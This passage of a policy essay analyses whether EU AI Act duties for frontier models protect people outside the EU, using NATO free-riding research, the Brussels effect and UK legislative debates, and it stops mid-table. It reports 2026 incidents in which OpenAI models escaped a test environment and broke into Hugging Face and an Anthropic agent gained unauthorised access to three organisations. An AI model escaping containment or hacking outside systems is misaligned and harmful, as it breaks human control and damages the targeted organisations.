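If this is right, larger allies should spend a larger percentage of their income on defence. In 1964, the United States spent 9.0% of its gross national product on defence, the UK 7.0%, Denmark 3.3% and Luxembourg 1.7%. Olson and Zeckhauser ranked 14 members by national product and by the share of it they spent on defence. The correlation between the two rankings, on a scale from −1 (opposite) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (identical), was 0.490 for 1964 and 0.635 for 1960. Both were statistically significant at the 5% level.

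They found a similar pattern at the United Nations, where larger countries tended to pay more relative to their assessed contributions in 1961 (a correlation of 0.404 across 97 members). The evidence on foreign aid was mixed. One set of figures gave a strong correlation of 0.770, but another, for 12 donors, gave 0.439, slightly too weak to be statistically significant.

NATO allies paid for shared infrastructure, such as pipelines and supply depots, by negotiated percentages, so each paid only part of the cost of any addition. For this spending the relation reversed, with a correlation of −0.538 between national income and the share of income spent, so smaller allies tended to pay a larger share of their income. Olson and Zeckhauser took this as evidence that the way costs are divided among members, rather than national character, explains who contributes. They acknowledged that the comparison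 was complicated by the location of the facilities, which stood in continental Europe, mostly in smaller member countries that earned money from the construction and eventually owned the results.

National benefits of that kind also help explain the exceptions. Portugal had one of the smallest economies in the alliance but spent 7.7% of its national output on defence, a share second only to that of the United States, while it was fighting an independence movement in Angola. A government may likewise pay for AI testing because it wants expertise for its own security services or a reputation that attracts firms. Singapore is so small that the worked model predicts it would make no effort at almost any level of spillover, yet it produces testing tools, perhaps because of national benefits like these.

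Olson and Zeckhauser also thought it useless to lecture small allies about fair shares, since small allies follow their own interests just as large ones do. They argued that large allies bargain from a weak position because they would hurt themselves most by withholding their contributions. Both points apply to the EU. For example, it could hardly threaten to repeal its safety duties until Switzerland contributed.

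The theory also has an exception for emergencies. Britain kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 even though it received more and more help as American forces joined it. People who are frightened enough may use a neighbour's effort to become safer rather than to save money. A government that saw frontier AI as an emergency might do the same.

### What later studies changed

Comparing the military spending of large and small allies is a weak test of free-riding. Plümper and Neumayer (2015), in *Free-riding in alliances*, argue that large countries have wider military interests, so the United States would spend a larger share of its income than Denmark even if nobody were free-riding. They instead measured how much the smaller allies' spending grew between 1956 and 1988 when American or Soviet spending grew. Most of those allies responded less than proportionally, which Plümper and Neumayer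 counted as free-riding. The smaller countries among them did not free-ride more than the larger ones. Location mattered more than size, since allies close to a Warsaw Pact country free-rode less once Portugal was excluded.

Their definition is broader than the one used here for AI. An ally that raised its spending by 0.8% when the Americans raised theirs by 1% could count as a free rider, even if it would have spent nothing extra without the American increase. The finding about size is more useful because it casts doubt on the thresholds the worked model gives for Switzerland and the UK. A government's sense of danger may predict its effort better than the size of its population does.

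Kuokštytė and Kuokštis (2024) tried to measure the cut directly in *A spatiotemporal analysis of NATO member states' defense spending*, using data on 27 allies up to 2021. They estimate that if all the other allies permanently raise their spending by 1%, a member reduces its own by 0.21 to 0.31% over 15 years. The first-year reduction is only about 0.016% in their longest run of data, because military budgets change slowly.

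That response is much weaker than in the worked model, where, at *s* = 0.1, a 1% rise in the bloc's effort cuts the neighbour's by about 1%. To match the NATO estimates, *s* would have to be around 0.04. Real governments may respond less than those in the model because they also spend on defence for reasons unrelated to their allies. Consistent with this, Pedersen, Ohrt and Svendsen (2023) find that small allies were still free-riding from 2009 to 2019, but less than the theory predicts, because contributing also brought them benefits of their own.

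The European Commission has had its enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models only since August 2026. If neighbours cut their testing budgets as gradually as NATO members cut military ones, it is too early to see the effect. Legislation may respond faster than spending, though, because lawmakers can decide to drop a bill within a week.

NATO is also an imperfect comparison because its members have promised in a treaty to help one another if attacked, while the EU has promised its neighbours nothing about AI. A cautious government should therefore rely on the AI Act less than Denmark relied on the United States.

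### Which parts of AI safety are public goods

Everything above applies only to the extent that one government's work protects another's people. Blomquist and colleagues find that whether "AI safety" is a global public good depends on which part of it one means. They note that recent international statements have used the phrase for different things. A 2024 statement by scientists meeting in Venice focused on safety protocols and ways of verifying them, while the Manhattan Declaration of the same year focused on shared scientific understanding.

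Economists sort goods by whether one user leaves less for others and whether the supplier can exclude people. A good that passes easily from user to user but that a supplier can withhold is a "club good", like a subscription journal. Applied to frontier AI, the sorting looks roughly like this:

| Part of AI safety | Does use leave less for others? | Can a supplier exclude outsiders? | Kind of good |
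|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety research | No | No | Public |
| Lower risk of an AI-assisted pandemic | No | No | Public |
| Confidential reports to the EU's AI Office | No | Yes | Club |
| Safeguards that a developer can vary by country | No | Yes | Club |
| Evaluators' time and computing power | Yes | Yes | Private |

Knowledge is the strongest case of a benefit that a neighbour can use without leaving the EU with less. Blomquist and colleagues argue that new methods for understanding models or making them more robust tend to spread, because AI researchers commonly publish early and share code. A Canadian laboratory can use a published method without asking the EU. The people and machines that produced the method are harder to share, because their time is limited. If the AI Office assigns its few specialists to one model, they are not available for the next, so a neighbour that asked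 for their help would reduce the time they have for the EU's own work.

Even knowledge may not spread freely if it also makes models more capable. Blomquist and colleagues call this the "safety-capability paradox". A better understanding of a model's internal workings could help a regulator find dangerous behaviour, but it could also help a rival build a stronger system, so governments might keep such findings secret. Blomquist and colleagues think that tools for detecting harmful output, testing protocols, incident response procedures and shutdown mechanisms are easier to separate from capabilities. These are also the easiest things for a neighbour to copy, so the EU's work on them is the most likely to lower the neighbour's costs.

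The report also records objections to the phrase itself. Calling safety a good for everyone may suggest that everyone is responsible for it, and so weaken the responsibility of the few companies and states that create most of the risk. Poorer countries may hear a demand that they accept rules written elsewhere, as some did in climate negotiations. Companies that had to share every safety advance might invest less in making them. The first objection affects how to judge free-riding. If developers ought to pay for making their own products safe, much of the cost was never governments' to pay, so a Swiss government that contributes nothing has avoided a smaller share of the total than it first appears.

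Blomquist and colleagues are less convincing when they write that safety measures naturally protect people beyond the jurisdiction that introduced them. Measures against a danger that crosses borders, such as a pathogen that someone designs with a model's help, do protect people elsewhere, but safeguards in a product do not necessarily do so. A developer could give only European users a feature for reporting harm or stricter limits on what a chatbot may tell a teenager.

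## Whether EU rules protect people outside the EU

In 2012, the law professor Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the EU's ability to change how companies behave around the world through market forces alone. If OpenAI makes a model safer to comply with EU rules and sells the same model in Canada, Canadians benefit even though their government has done nothing. This is the de facto Brussels effect, and the first premise of the free-riding argument depends on it.

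### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford expects companies to apply one jurisdiction's rules worldwide only if that jurisdiction has a large market, can write and enforce rules, and has stricter rules than other jurisdictions. The targets of those rules must also be unable to move out of its reach, and splitting a product or practice by country must be costly for companies.

A developer that has already paid to train a model has a strong reason to sell it in the EU, a market of 450 million people. Mok, in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*, doubts that the Brussels effect is as strong for AI as it was for earlier digital services, but he accepts that the size of the European market matters as much as before.

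The EU's ability to enforce its rules is more doubtful. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the Commission's powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Pisonero Hernández reports in the news service Agence Europe that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), published by the Chinese business news service Yicai.

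The EU's rules are stricter than others, but mostly in ways that help people outside the EU least. The Code of Practice lets each developer define its own risk tiers, much as several developers already did. The EU goes further by requiring a confidential report before release, giving external evaluators access, and letting the Commission order a recall. The report and the recall are both matters between a developer and the EU's own regulator.

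A developer that moves from San Francisco to Dubai is still bound by the Act if it sells in the EU, though it could stop selling there. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) argue in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* that companies are more likely to leave the EU market if compliance makes a product so much more expensive or so much worse that customers stop buying it. This risk seems small for frontier models, because the safety duties add paperwork and testing but change little that a chatbot user would notice.

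### What developers can vary by country

Whether a model is costly to split depends on which part of it a rule affects. Let *G* be the extra profit that a developer would make outside the EU from a version with weaker safeguards, and *D* the cost of making and maintaining that second version. The developer will sell one version everywhere if *D* is greater than *G*. Suppose the weaker version would earn an extra €10 million a year. If it needs its own round of safety training and its own tests, at €40 million, the developer will not bother. If it needs only a setting that switches off a filter for users outside the EU, at €100,000, the developer will probably split. (The figures are invented.)

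Siegmann and Anderljung call the expensive case "early forking", in which a developer changes a basic feature early in development and must then maintain two sets of technology. Developers train a frontier model's weights once for the whole world. Removing dangerous biology papers from the training data, or training the model to refuse certain requests, changes those weights. Developers add other features afterwards, such as age limits, connections to a user's email, and classifiers that scan questions and answers. They can vary these by the user's location, and they can also choose which countries to serve.

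Some safeguards make sense only if a developer applies them worldwide. Guarding only the European copies of a model's weights would be pointless, because a thief would take the worst-guarded copy. Similarly, a developer that blocked help with designing pathogens only for European users would leave Europeans exposed to an outbreak that began in Brazil, so it could hardly argue that it had dealt with the risk "at Union level". When dangers cross borders, EU rules meant to protect Europeans should therefore also protect people elsewhere, unless the developer keeps the model off the EU market entirely.

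How a rule defines the people it covers also affects how easily a company can apply it only to them. The US export control order against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable applied to foreign nationals inside the United States as well as outside it. The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* explains that Anthropic could not practically apply the order on servers that many customers share, so it switched the models off for everyone. About three weeks later, the company announced that the government had lifted the controls, DW reported. A company can usually infer which country a user is in, but not the user's citizenship. The AI Act applies according to where a developer offers its model, so a company can comply country by country far more easily.

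### A forecast from 2022

Siegmann and Anderljung published their forecast in August 2022, before ChatGPT was released and when the draft AI Act placed no duties on general-purpose models. They tentatively concluded that a de facto effect was likely for parts of the law, especially for "high-risk" products from large American companies. They expected it for medical devices, some systems for managing workers and some legal technology, but thought it less likely for credit scoring and government uses, where markets are more regional.

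That main forecast is still untested because the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties. Their remarks on what they called foundation models have held up well. They noted that legislators might add requirements for general-purpose systems, which happened. They also thought EU rules might have a de facto effect on such models even without those requirements, because developers might want any product built on their models to meet EU requirements by default.

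The paper also rated the EU's regulatory capacity as high, which looks optimistic given a unit of 36 people. It thought a "Washington effect" unlikely because the United States would probably not pass stricter laws than the EU. The United States has not, but the paper did not consider that a government could switch off a model at its source, and the export control order changed what people in every country could use within hours.

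### Who signed the Code of Practice

The list of signatories gives some idea of how many developers accept the EU's version of good practice. The September 2026 version of the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 organisations that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright.

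Meta refused to sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the Act (Euronews, 2025). The refusal matters more now because Meta announced in October 2026 that its Muse Wonder model matched ChatGPT and Claude. Meta had not said whether it would publish the model's weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*). The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek are also missing from the list of signatories.

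A company's signature is encouraging but weak evidence that a neighbouring country is protected, since the company promises nothing to Canada or Japan by signing. It would still be odd for a company to write separate safety frameworks for its European customers and everyone else when both groups use the same model weights. People outside the EU benefit in practice because the company wants to avoid doing the work twice.

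When a developer publishes a model's weights, people in every country can download the same model, including any safety training. But users can remove that training, and no regulator can recall the copies already on their computers. The AI Act therefore gives less lasting protection to a neighbouring country whose companies mostly use downloaded Chinese models than to one whose companies use OpenAI's or Anthropic's models over the internet.

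### What the EU received late or not at all

A developer that withholds a product from the EU shows that it can treat the EU separately. The fullest evidence is in *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) study of 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The EU received 11% of them later than the United States or not at all, and the UK 7%. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% for the EU and 15% for the UK.

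The study attributes 56 of its 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation, usually data protection law. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any. This is only weak evidence that the Act does not cause delays, because its duties for general-purpose models applied only during the last ten months of the data and the Commission could not yet enforce them. But delays became rarer over time, and companies released every public model in the EU and UK on time in the first five months of 2026.

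Products built on models have been delayed or withheld in the EU more than the models themselves. TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* reports that in 2025 Meta excluded Europe from the release of its Llama 4 models, and that its chatbots for WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram arrived there 18 months after their American launch. Google's AI search summaries came nine months late, and at first only to eight member states. In June 2026, Apple said its new Siri AI would not be available on iPhones and iPads in the EU. Meta launched Muse, an agent that can book appointments and handle email, in the United States on 8 September 2026 and then in Canada. It reached Britain in November and the EU on 7 December, according to iTouch.hu's *Meta Muse AI ügynök elérhető az EU-ban* (2026).

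Apple blamed the delay on the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to give rivals equal access. Apple said the Commission's reading of the law would force it to open users' data to other assistants without proper protection (Chan, 2026, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*). The Commission replied that the law did not stop Apple from launching anything, and that Apple had simply asked for an 18-month exemption. Siegmann and Anderljung had guessed in 2022 that much of this law would have little de facto effect abroad, because companies could cheaply treat Europe differently. The Siri dispute fits that guess, since Apple did not open the iPhone to rival assistants worldwide.

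CEPA, a Washington think tank, reported that many European policymakers suspected firms of holding back products from Europe to make a political point, while the firms said they were being prudent. If the policymakers are right, the delays make the rules look harder to meet than they are. Even so, the delays show that companies can leave Europe out of a launch when it suits them.

None of this shows whether the version eventually released in Europe is safer, or whether other countries get the same one. Outsiders can't easily find out. In September 2026 the Commission declined to comment on which versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were available in the EU, according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

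### The comparison with data protection

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, is the usual example of the Brussels effect. Mok notes that many multinational companies extended their European compliance to other parts of the world and that many governments modelled laws on the GDPR. Its maximum fine is 4% of worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher, compared with 3% or €15 million for general-purpose models under the AI Act.

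Yet companies chose which parts to extend. Microsoft offered the GDPR's main rights to its consumers everywhere. Facebook, by contrast, moved about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from contracts with its Irish company to contracts with its American one shortly before the GDPR applied. They kept using much the same website but could no longer complain to an Irish regulator.

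Practices built into shared technology spread more reliably. In *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (2022), Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues tracked more than 110,000 websites from a year before the GDPR applied until six months after. The sites substantially cut their connections to outside technology companies, such as advertising and tracking services. Sites that the law did not bind did the same, which gave their American visitors some privacy but no legal rights.

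If frontier AI follows the same pattern as the GDPR, people outside the EU will get the changes made to the model but no rights against the developer. The AI Act will probably protect them less than this comparison suggests. Visitors can check how many trackers a website uses, but nobody outside a developer can easily see whether its safety testing was thorough. The GDPR also set out fairly definite rights, whereas the duties for frontier models mostly require a developer to carry out a process and act on what it finds.

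### Whether the effect has faded

Mok argues that the Brussels effect is weaker for AI than it was for social media and online shopping because governments' aims have changed. The United States mostly left companies in those earlier industries alone, and they accepted European rules to gain access to the European market. The American and Chinese governments now treat AI as a contest and use subsidies and export controls to compete. Other countries want models trained on their own languages, AI companies of their own, and control over their data. Within Europe, critics in France and Germany say the AI Act burdens start-ups. Mok concludes that Europe has to actively persuade other countries to adopt its approach, because access to its market is no longer a strong enough incentive.

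Much of this concerns whether other governments will copy the EU's law, but people outside the EU can benefit from it even if their governments don't copy it. If the Korean government rejected the AI Act and funded a Korean language model, Koreans could still use ChatGPT. National models would weaken the effect only if they replaced the American models that the EU regulates, or if their makers never sold in Europe.

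American policy is a more serious problem for the argument. The GovAI study suggests that US national security decisions may now limit Europeans' access to frontier models more than European regulation does. A government that can cut off access has some bargaining power over foreign regulators of its companies. If the Commission decided not to enforce its rules against an American developer to avoid a dispute with Washington, people outside the EU would lose any protection that enforcement would have given them.

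Most of the large American developers signed the Code, and legislators left the frontier duties in place when they postponed others. The legal basis for an effect outside the EU therefore remains, but that doesn't show the effect exists. The best evidence would be a safeguard that a developer added because of the AI Act and kept for users everywhere, and no well-documented example has emerged yet. For now, the claim that the Act makes frontier models safer for people outside the EU rests mainly on the economics of maintaining separate versions of a model for different markets.

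### Enforcement since August 2026

Developers will probably take EU duties more seriously if they expect the Commission to use its powers. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, only three weeks after those powers took effect, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September, KIberblick reports, a Commission spokesman said it was "high time" for developers to get their advanced models under control and mentioned recalls as an option in extreme cases.

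Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked outside organisations. One case was the Hugging Face break-in. In the other, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the first requests had gone to developers of the most advanced models around the world and covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor use of their models.

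The EU's questions may help people outside the EU. If OpenAI discovers, while preparing its answer, that agents can escape from its test environments, it will presumably fix those environments for its own sake, making people in every country a little safer. But people outside the EU may not see the answer. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces the EU's new procedural rules, which have applied since 10 August and include protection for confidential information. A Japanese official can learn from a news report that an inquiry exists, but has no right to read what the company wrote.

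### What an outsider receives

The protection that the EU produces therefore divides roughly as follows.

| Protection | Does it reach people outside the EU? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training in the model | Probably | One set of weights usually serves every country |
| Security of the weights | Probably | A thief can use a stolen copy anywhere |
| Published safety frameworks and summaries | Yes | Anyone can read them online |
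| Filters, age limits and product features | The developer decides | They are cheap to vary by country |
| Full model reports and incident notices | Mostly not | Developers send them to the AI Office in confidence |
| Outside evaluators' findings | Only if someone publishes or shares them | The Code gives other governments no right to see them |
| Orders to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Not directly | They apply to the EU market |
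| Complaints and redress | Hardly | The AI Office acts for people in the EU |

Public documents cross borders most easily. OpenAI, for example, publishes "system cards", which describe how it tested a model and what it found, and a Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. A Swiss official can read both on the day they appear. But a document protects people only if someone acts on it. A government without staff who can judge a system card gains little from it, which is one reason governments that rely on the EU's rules still need evaluation capacity.

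Incident reports required by the Code may not reach people outside the EU. Suppose a model helps an attacker shut down a French power station. A developer that has signed the Code must tell the AI Office within two days. Canadian power companies may use the same model and face the same attacker, but neither the developer nor the AI Office has a duty under the Code to warn them. They may have to wait until they hear about the attack from the press or from French engineers.

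The Commission's harshest measure, removing a dangerous model from the EU market, may protect people outside the EU less than requiring a repair. If the AI Office tells a developer to repair the model, and the repair changes the weights, users everywhere will probably receive it. But if the developer withdraws the model from the EU instead, it can keep selling the unrepaired version in Britain and Japan. Other governments could at least treat a withdrawal as a warning, provided they had the power to act on it.

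高 reports that the AI Office has opened a channel through which any person or organisation can report a suspected breach. That wording does not exclude people abroad, so a Swiss hospital might be able to use the channel. But the AI Office decides which complaints to pursue, and its powers concern risks to the Union. Even a successful complaint would not bring the hospital compensation, which it would have to seek under Swiss law or its contract with the developer.

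The list suggests that the spillover is partial. It is probably highest for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and it may be close to zero for harm to individual users. In the worked model with two governments, a spillover of only 2% is enough for Switzerland to stop making its own effort, so even a very pessimistic reading of the list suggests that Switzerland has a reason to free-ride.

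### Models that never leave the developer

The incidents of 2026 expose a gap in the AI Act that affects people both inside and outside the EU. Both incidents involved models that were being tested, and the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The lawyers Constantin cites argue that this exemption puts the incidents beyond the AI Office's power.

The Act also supports the opposite reading, because its safety duties extend to risks that stem from a model's development. The Commission also counts some internal use as placing a model on the market, such as when a service for others depends on the model. This might cover a developer that uses an unreleased model to write the code for its public chatbot, but not one that uses it only to help design the next model. The question will remain unsettled until the Court of Justice rules on it.

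The Commission is paying attention to the problem. On 9 October 2026 its scientific panel held a special meeting on models that had escaped control, whether people will still be able to monitor them, and models that improve themselves. But the Brussels effect usually arises because developers accept EU duties in return for access to European customers. That incentive is missing when a model has no customers, and the EU can then withhold only the right to sell the developer's other models.

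An escaped AI agent could break into a hospital in Toronto even if the model had never been on sale in Europe. For protection against this danger, people outside the EU depend much more on the developer's home government. American or Californian officials can visit the developer's offices, question employees and go to a local court before a model has any users.

### What would exist without the EU

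American states are a second source of protection. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report with each new frontier model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. They must also regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks they have found in using their models internally, which covers some of what EU rules may not. New York has a similar law.

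For public documents, the EU adds little that people outside the EU would not get from California. Its penalties are stronger. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, while the EU could fine a company with €20 billion in turnover up to €600 million. The EU also gives outside evaluators access through the Code, and California's law does not require outside evaluation.

Company policies also account for some of the protection that people outside the EU receive. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks for testing dangerous capabilities by May 2024, before the AI Act entered into force. Companies have their own reasons to test, since a model that helped to cause a disaster would ruin the company that sold it. The EU may still have contributed to those frameworks, because companies knew by then that regulation was coming and may have wanted to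 influence it. CSIS describes the broad agreement on frontier rules as the result of governments and companies adjusting to one another, which makes it hard to say who was responsible for any single practice.

Voluntary policies also have limits that companies admit. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators and a waiver from competition law so developers could coordinate on safety. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, points out that much of this was already law in Europe. A developer could hire evaluators without anyone's permission, so a request for rules suggests it fears falling behind rivals that do not hire them. Binding rules in a large market reduce that fear because they apply to the rivals too.

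In the worked model, state laws and company policies reduce *y*, the protection that the EU itself adds, but do not change *s*, the share that crosses the border. A government deciding how much to spend may not care which source protects its people. If they are safer because of California, it has the same reason to do less, and it would then be free-riding on California. But the source matters when one of them fails. Congress could replace the state laws with a weaker federal one, and a developer can rewrite its own policy at any time. A neighbour that had attributed all of this protection to the EU might not notice how much it had lost.

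## The United Kingdom

Britain promised binding rules on frontier developers in 2024 but had dropped the plan by 2026, while the EU's duties for the same developers were coming into force. This is consistent with free-riding, but also with a government that feared offending Washington or no longer believed a British law could work.

### A promise that lapsed

Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised binding regulation of the few companies that develop the most powerful models. In that month's King's Speech, which sets out planned laws, the new government weakened this to a pledge to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" and named no bill. Developers already let the state's testing body, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), examine some models before release under voluntary agreements. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told a Financial Times conference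 that the planned law would make those agreements legally binding.

Ministers had hoped to publish the bill before Christmas. In February 2025 the Guardian reported, citing Labour sources, that they had delayed it to align with Donald Trump's new administration. In June the paper reported a further delay of at least a year because ministers wanted a larger bill that also dealt with copyright. The King's Speech of May 2026 contained no AI regulation bill, and the plan for compulsory testing lapsed.

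Peers asked for an explanation in a debate on 4 June 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, called the promise "a manifesto commitment abandoned without explanation". Baroness Lloyd, replying for the government, said that AI is a general-purpose technology, that ministers prefer to regulate most AI systems at the point of use, and that existing regulators understand their own sectors. She added that laws such as the Online Safety Act already apply to AI. When Lord Harper, a Conservative, said he had still not heard why the government had changed its approach, she gave much the same answer. She did not respond to a Labour colleague, Baroness Alexander, who had asked whether Britain would require testing before release.

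AI was just as general-purpose in 2024, so this does not explain what changed. Lloyd's answer is also a better reply to the many speakers who wanted one law or one regulator for AI in every sector. A minister can reasonably tell them that the medicines regulator understands drug software better than a new AI body would. But the 2024 promise concerned only the developers of the most powerful models. If one of those models helps somebody design a pathogen, no sector regulator is likely to be watching at the point of use. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), found a related weakness: developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the businesses that use their models, even though those businesses are often badly placed to spot the risks.

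### The clause in the cyber security bill

Pressure to legislate grew in the autumn, after reports that AI agents built by American developers had carried out cyberattacks on government bodies abroad. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister in Andy Burnham's new government, told the MP Liam Byrne in a letter of 23 September only that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026).

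He was blunter at Labour's party conference, where he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He argued that Britain lacks the energy and data centres to build superintelligence (AI that could surpass human control), and that copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier model in Britain anyway. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, thought the copyright claim overstated the law, since a developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit but probably not a criminal charge.

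Even if Narayan had the law right, a ban on building such models in Britain would not affect models built in California. A similar problem arose in Getty Images' lawsuit against the image-model developer Stability AI, where Getty dropped its claim about training because it accepted that there was no evidence of any training in Britain.

By 12 October the government had changed its position slightly. In a written statement to MPs, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Narayan said the government could not rely solely on developers to assess the risks of their own technology. He was considering how to strengthen the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects services such as health, energy and drinking water, so that operators would report near misses and others could learn from AI incidents. In a speech the same day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026),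 he promised to "legislate wherever necessary".

The government tabled its amendment on 19 October. The amendment is meant to establish how AI-related security incidents occur and prevent them from happening again, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Ministers would set the details later through secondary legislation, after consulting industry.

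In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) reads the clause far more broadly. She argues that if an energy company used an AI model, the bill could treat the model's developer as a critical supplier, wherever it was based. Ministers could then inspect the developer, require it to test its models and punish it for refusing. She objects that the government introduced the clause at the last stage for substantial amendments, which left Parliament little time to examine it.

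Both accounts may be accurate, because ministers were describing how they meant to use the power and Smith was describing what the wording would allow. On her reading, the clause would give Britain its first real authority over a frontier developer, but only if an essential service depended on that developer's model. It would not require anyone to test a model before release.

### Ten gaps

A month later, on 18 November, a committee of MPs chaired by Byrne set out what a fuller law would have to cover. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praises AISI as an internationally recognised centre of expertise but points out that it is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation "does not guarantee access" to new models before release. It also does not guarantee that a developer will disclose an incident, or act when AISI thinks a model is dangerous and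 the developer disagrees.

The committee identifies ten gaps in British law. The table lists each gap with the nearest EU rule and a rough judgment of whether Britain could close it alone.

| Gap in British law | Nearest EU rule | Could Britain close it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds | Developers set their own risk tiers under the Code of Practice | Yes |
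| Legal power to obtain access to models | The Commission can demand access | For models on sale in Britain |
| Independent checks on safety claims | The Code gives outside evaluators access | For models on sale in Britain |
| Controls on internal use, training and containment | Lawyers dispute how far the AI Act reaches | Hardly, if the laboratory is abroad |
| Safety evidence before release | A confidential report to the AI Office | For models on sale in Britain |
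| Compulsory incident reporting | A duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office | For firms that trade in Britain |
| Power to restrict or halt deployment | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall | Within Britain |
| Safeguards for irreversible release | The safety duties also cover open models | Hardly, once the weights are online |
| Liability and redress | Little in the AI Act itself | Yes, through British courts |
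| Protection for whistleblowers | EU whistleblower law covers breaches of the Act | For staff in Britain |

Most of these EU rules give British officials no information or powers, even if they make British residents safer. A minister who wanted to know whether a developer had repaired a model for British users as well as European ones would have to ask the developer, which might not answer.

The committee thinks no single measure would be enough and suggests that five approaches may be needed together: targeted laws against known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and international cooperation, including a convention on AI safety. It asks the government for a strategy that explains how existing and new laws would fit together.

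The duty to prevent harm is the most ambitious of these. Unlike the AI Act's duties, which mainly concern process, it could make a developer answerable for the result. A developer that already complied with the AI Act would therefore face a new legal risk in the UK. A British law of this kind would be more likely to drive a firm away than a copy of the EU's.

### Reynolds's case against a law

Over the next three weeks, several senior figures sounded more alarmed than the government's legislative plans suggested. On 30 November, Burnham read out part of a letter from AISI to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the institute warned that companies were speeding up development by using AI to build their next models. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line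 in the sand* (2026), called on nations to unite behind the principle that humans must always keep control. The head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, said that testing before release should become the norm.

On 6 December Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds told the BBC that none of this justified a new law. He said that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty and that no single country could pass such a law on its own (Constantin, 2026, *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*). He also worried about what would happen if Britain legislated and, as a result, "lost access to the frontier models". He said that proposing rules with no one to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules.

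Reynolds's claim that no single country could pass such a law is doubtful if taken literally, since Parliament has the power to pass one and the US state of Illinois has approved a law that requires outside evaluation. He presumably meant that one country's law would not control the danger. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, reports that he said it was "not as easy" as passing a law. Business Quarter, in *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), reports that he pointed to the concentration of frontier development in the United States and China.

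Byrne replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. His committee accepts that most of the leading developers are outside Britain's jurisdiction, but this does not contradict his reply. Although Britain cannot send inspectors into an office in San Francisco, it can forbid a developer to sell a model to British customers until someone independent has tested it. The EU makes Californian firms comply with its rules in roughly this way.

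British regulators have done something similar in other fields. In the June debate Lord Black pointed out that Google had just promised publishers around the world more control over how it uses their work, after Britain's competition authority imposed binding conditions on its search business. He said this proved that big technology firms "will not flee" from proportionate rules. Lord Black chairs the News Media Association, whose members stood to gain, and Google had a large British search business to protect. Still, a British rule changed a global product, which is close to the opposite of what Reynolds fears.

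Byrne's answer is much weaker where Britain has no sale to forbid, as when an American laboratory uses an unreleased model internally. Britain also has little power over a Chinese developer that posts its model's weights online and has no British business, and the committee itself notes that such models are easy to adopt and hard to control after release. Reynolds is right that Britain needs other countries' help with these two dangers. His argument is weaker for independent testing of commercial models, because developers want to sell those models in Britain.

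### Three different reasons

"Others will do it", "we cannot do it alone" and "we would lose access" are all reasons for not legislating, but only the first is free-riding. Each also implies something different about what would change a minister's mind.

| Reason | What would lead Britain to legislate | Who has given it |
|---|---|---|
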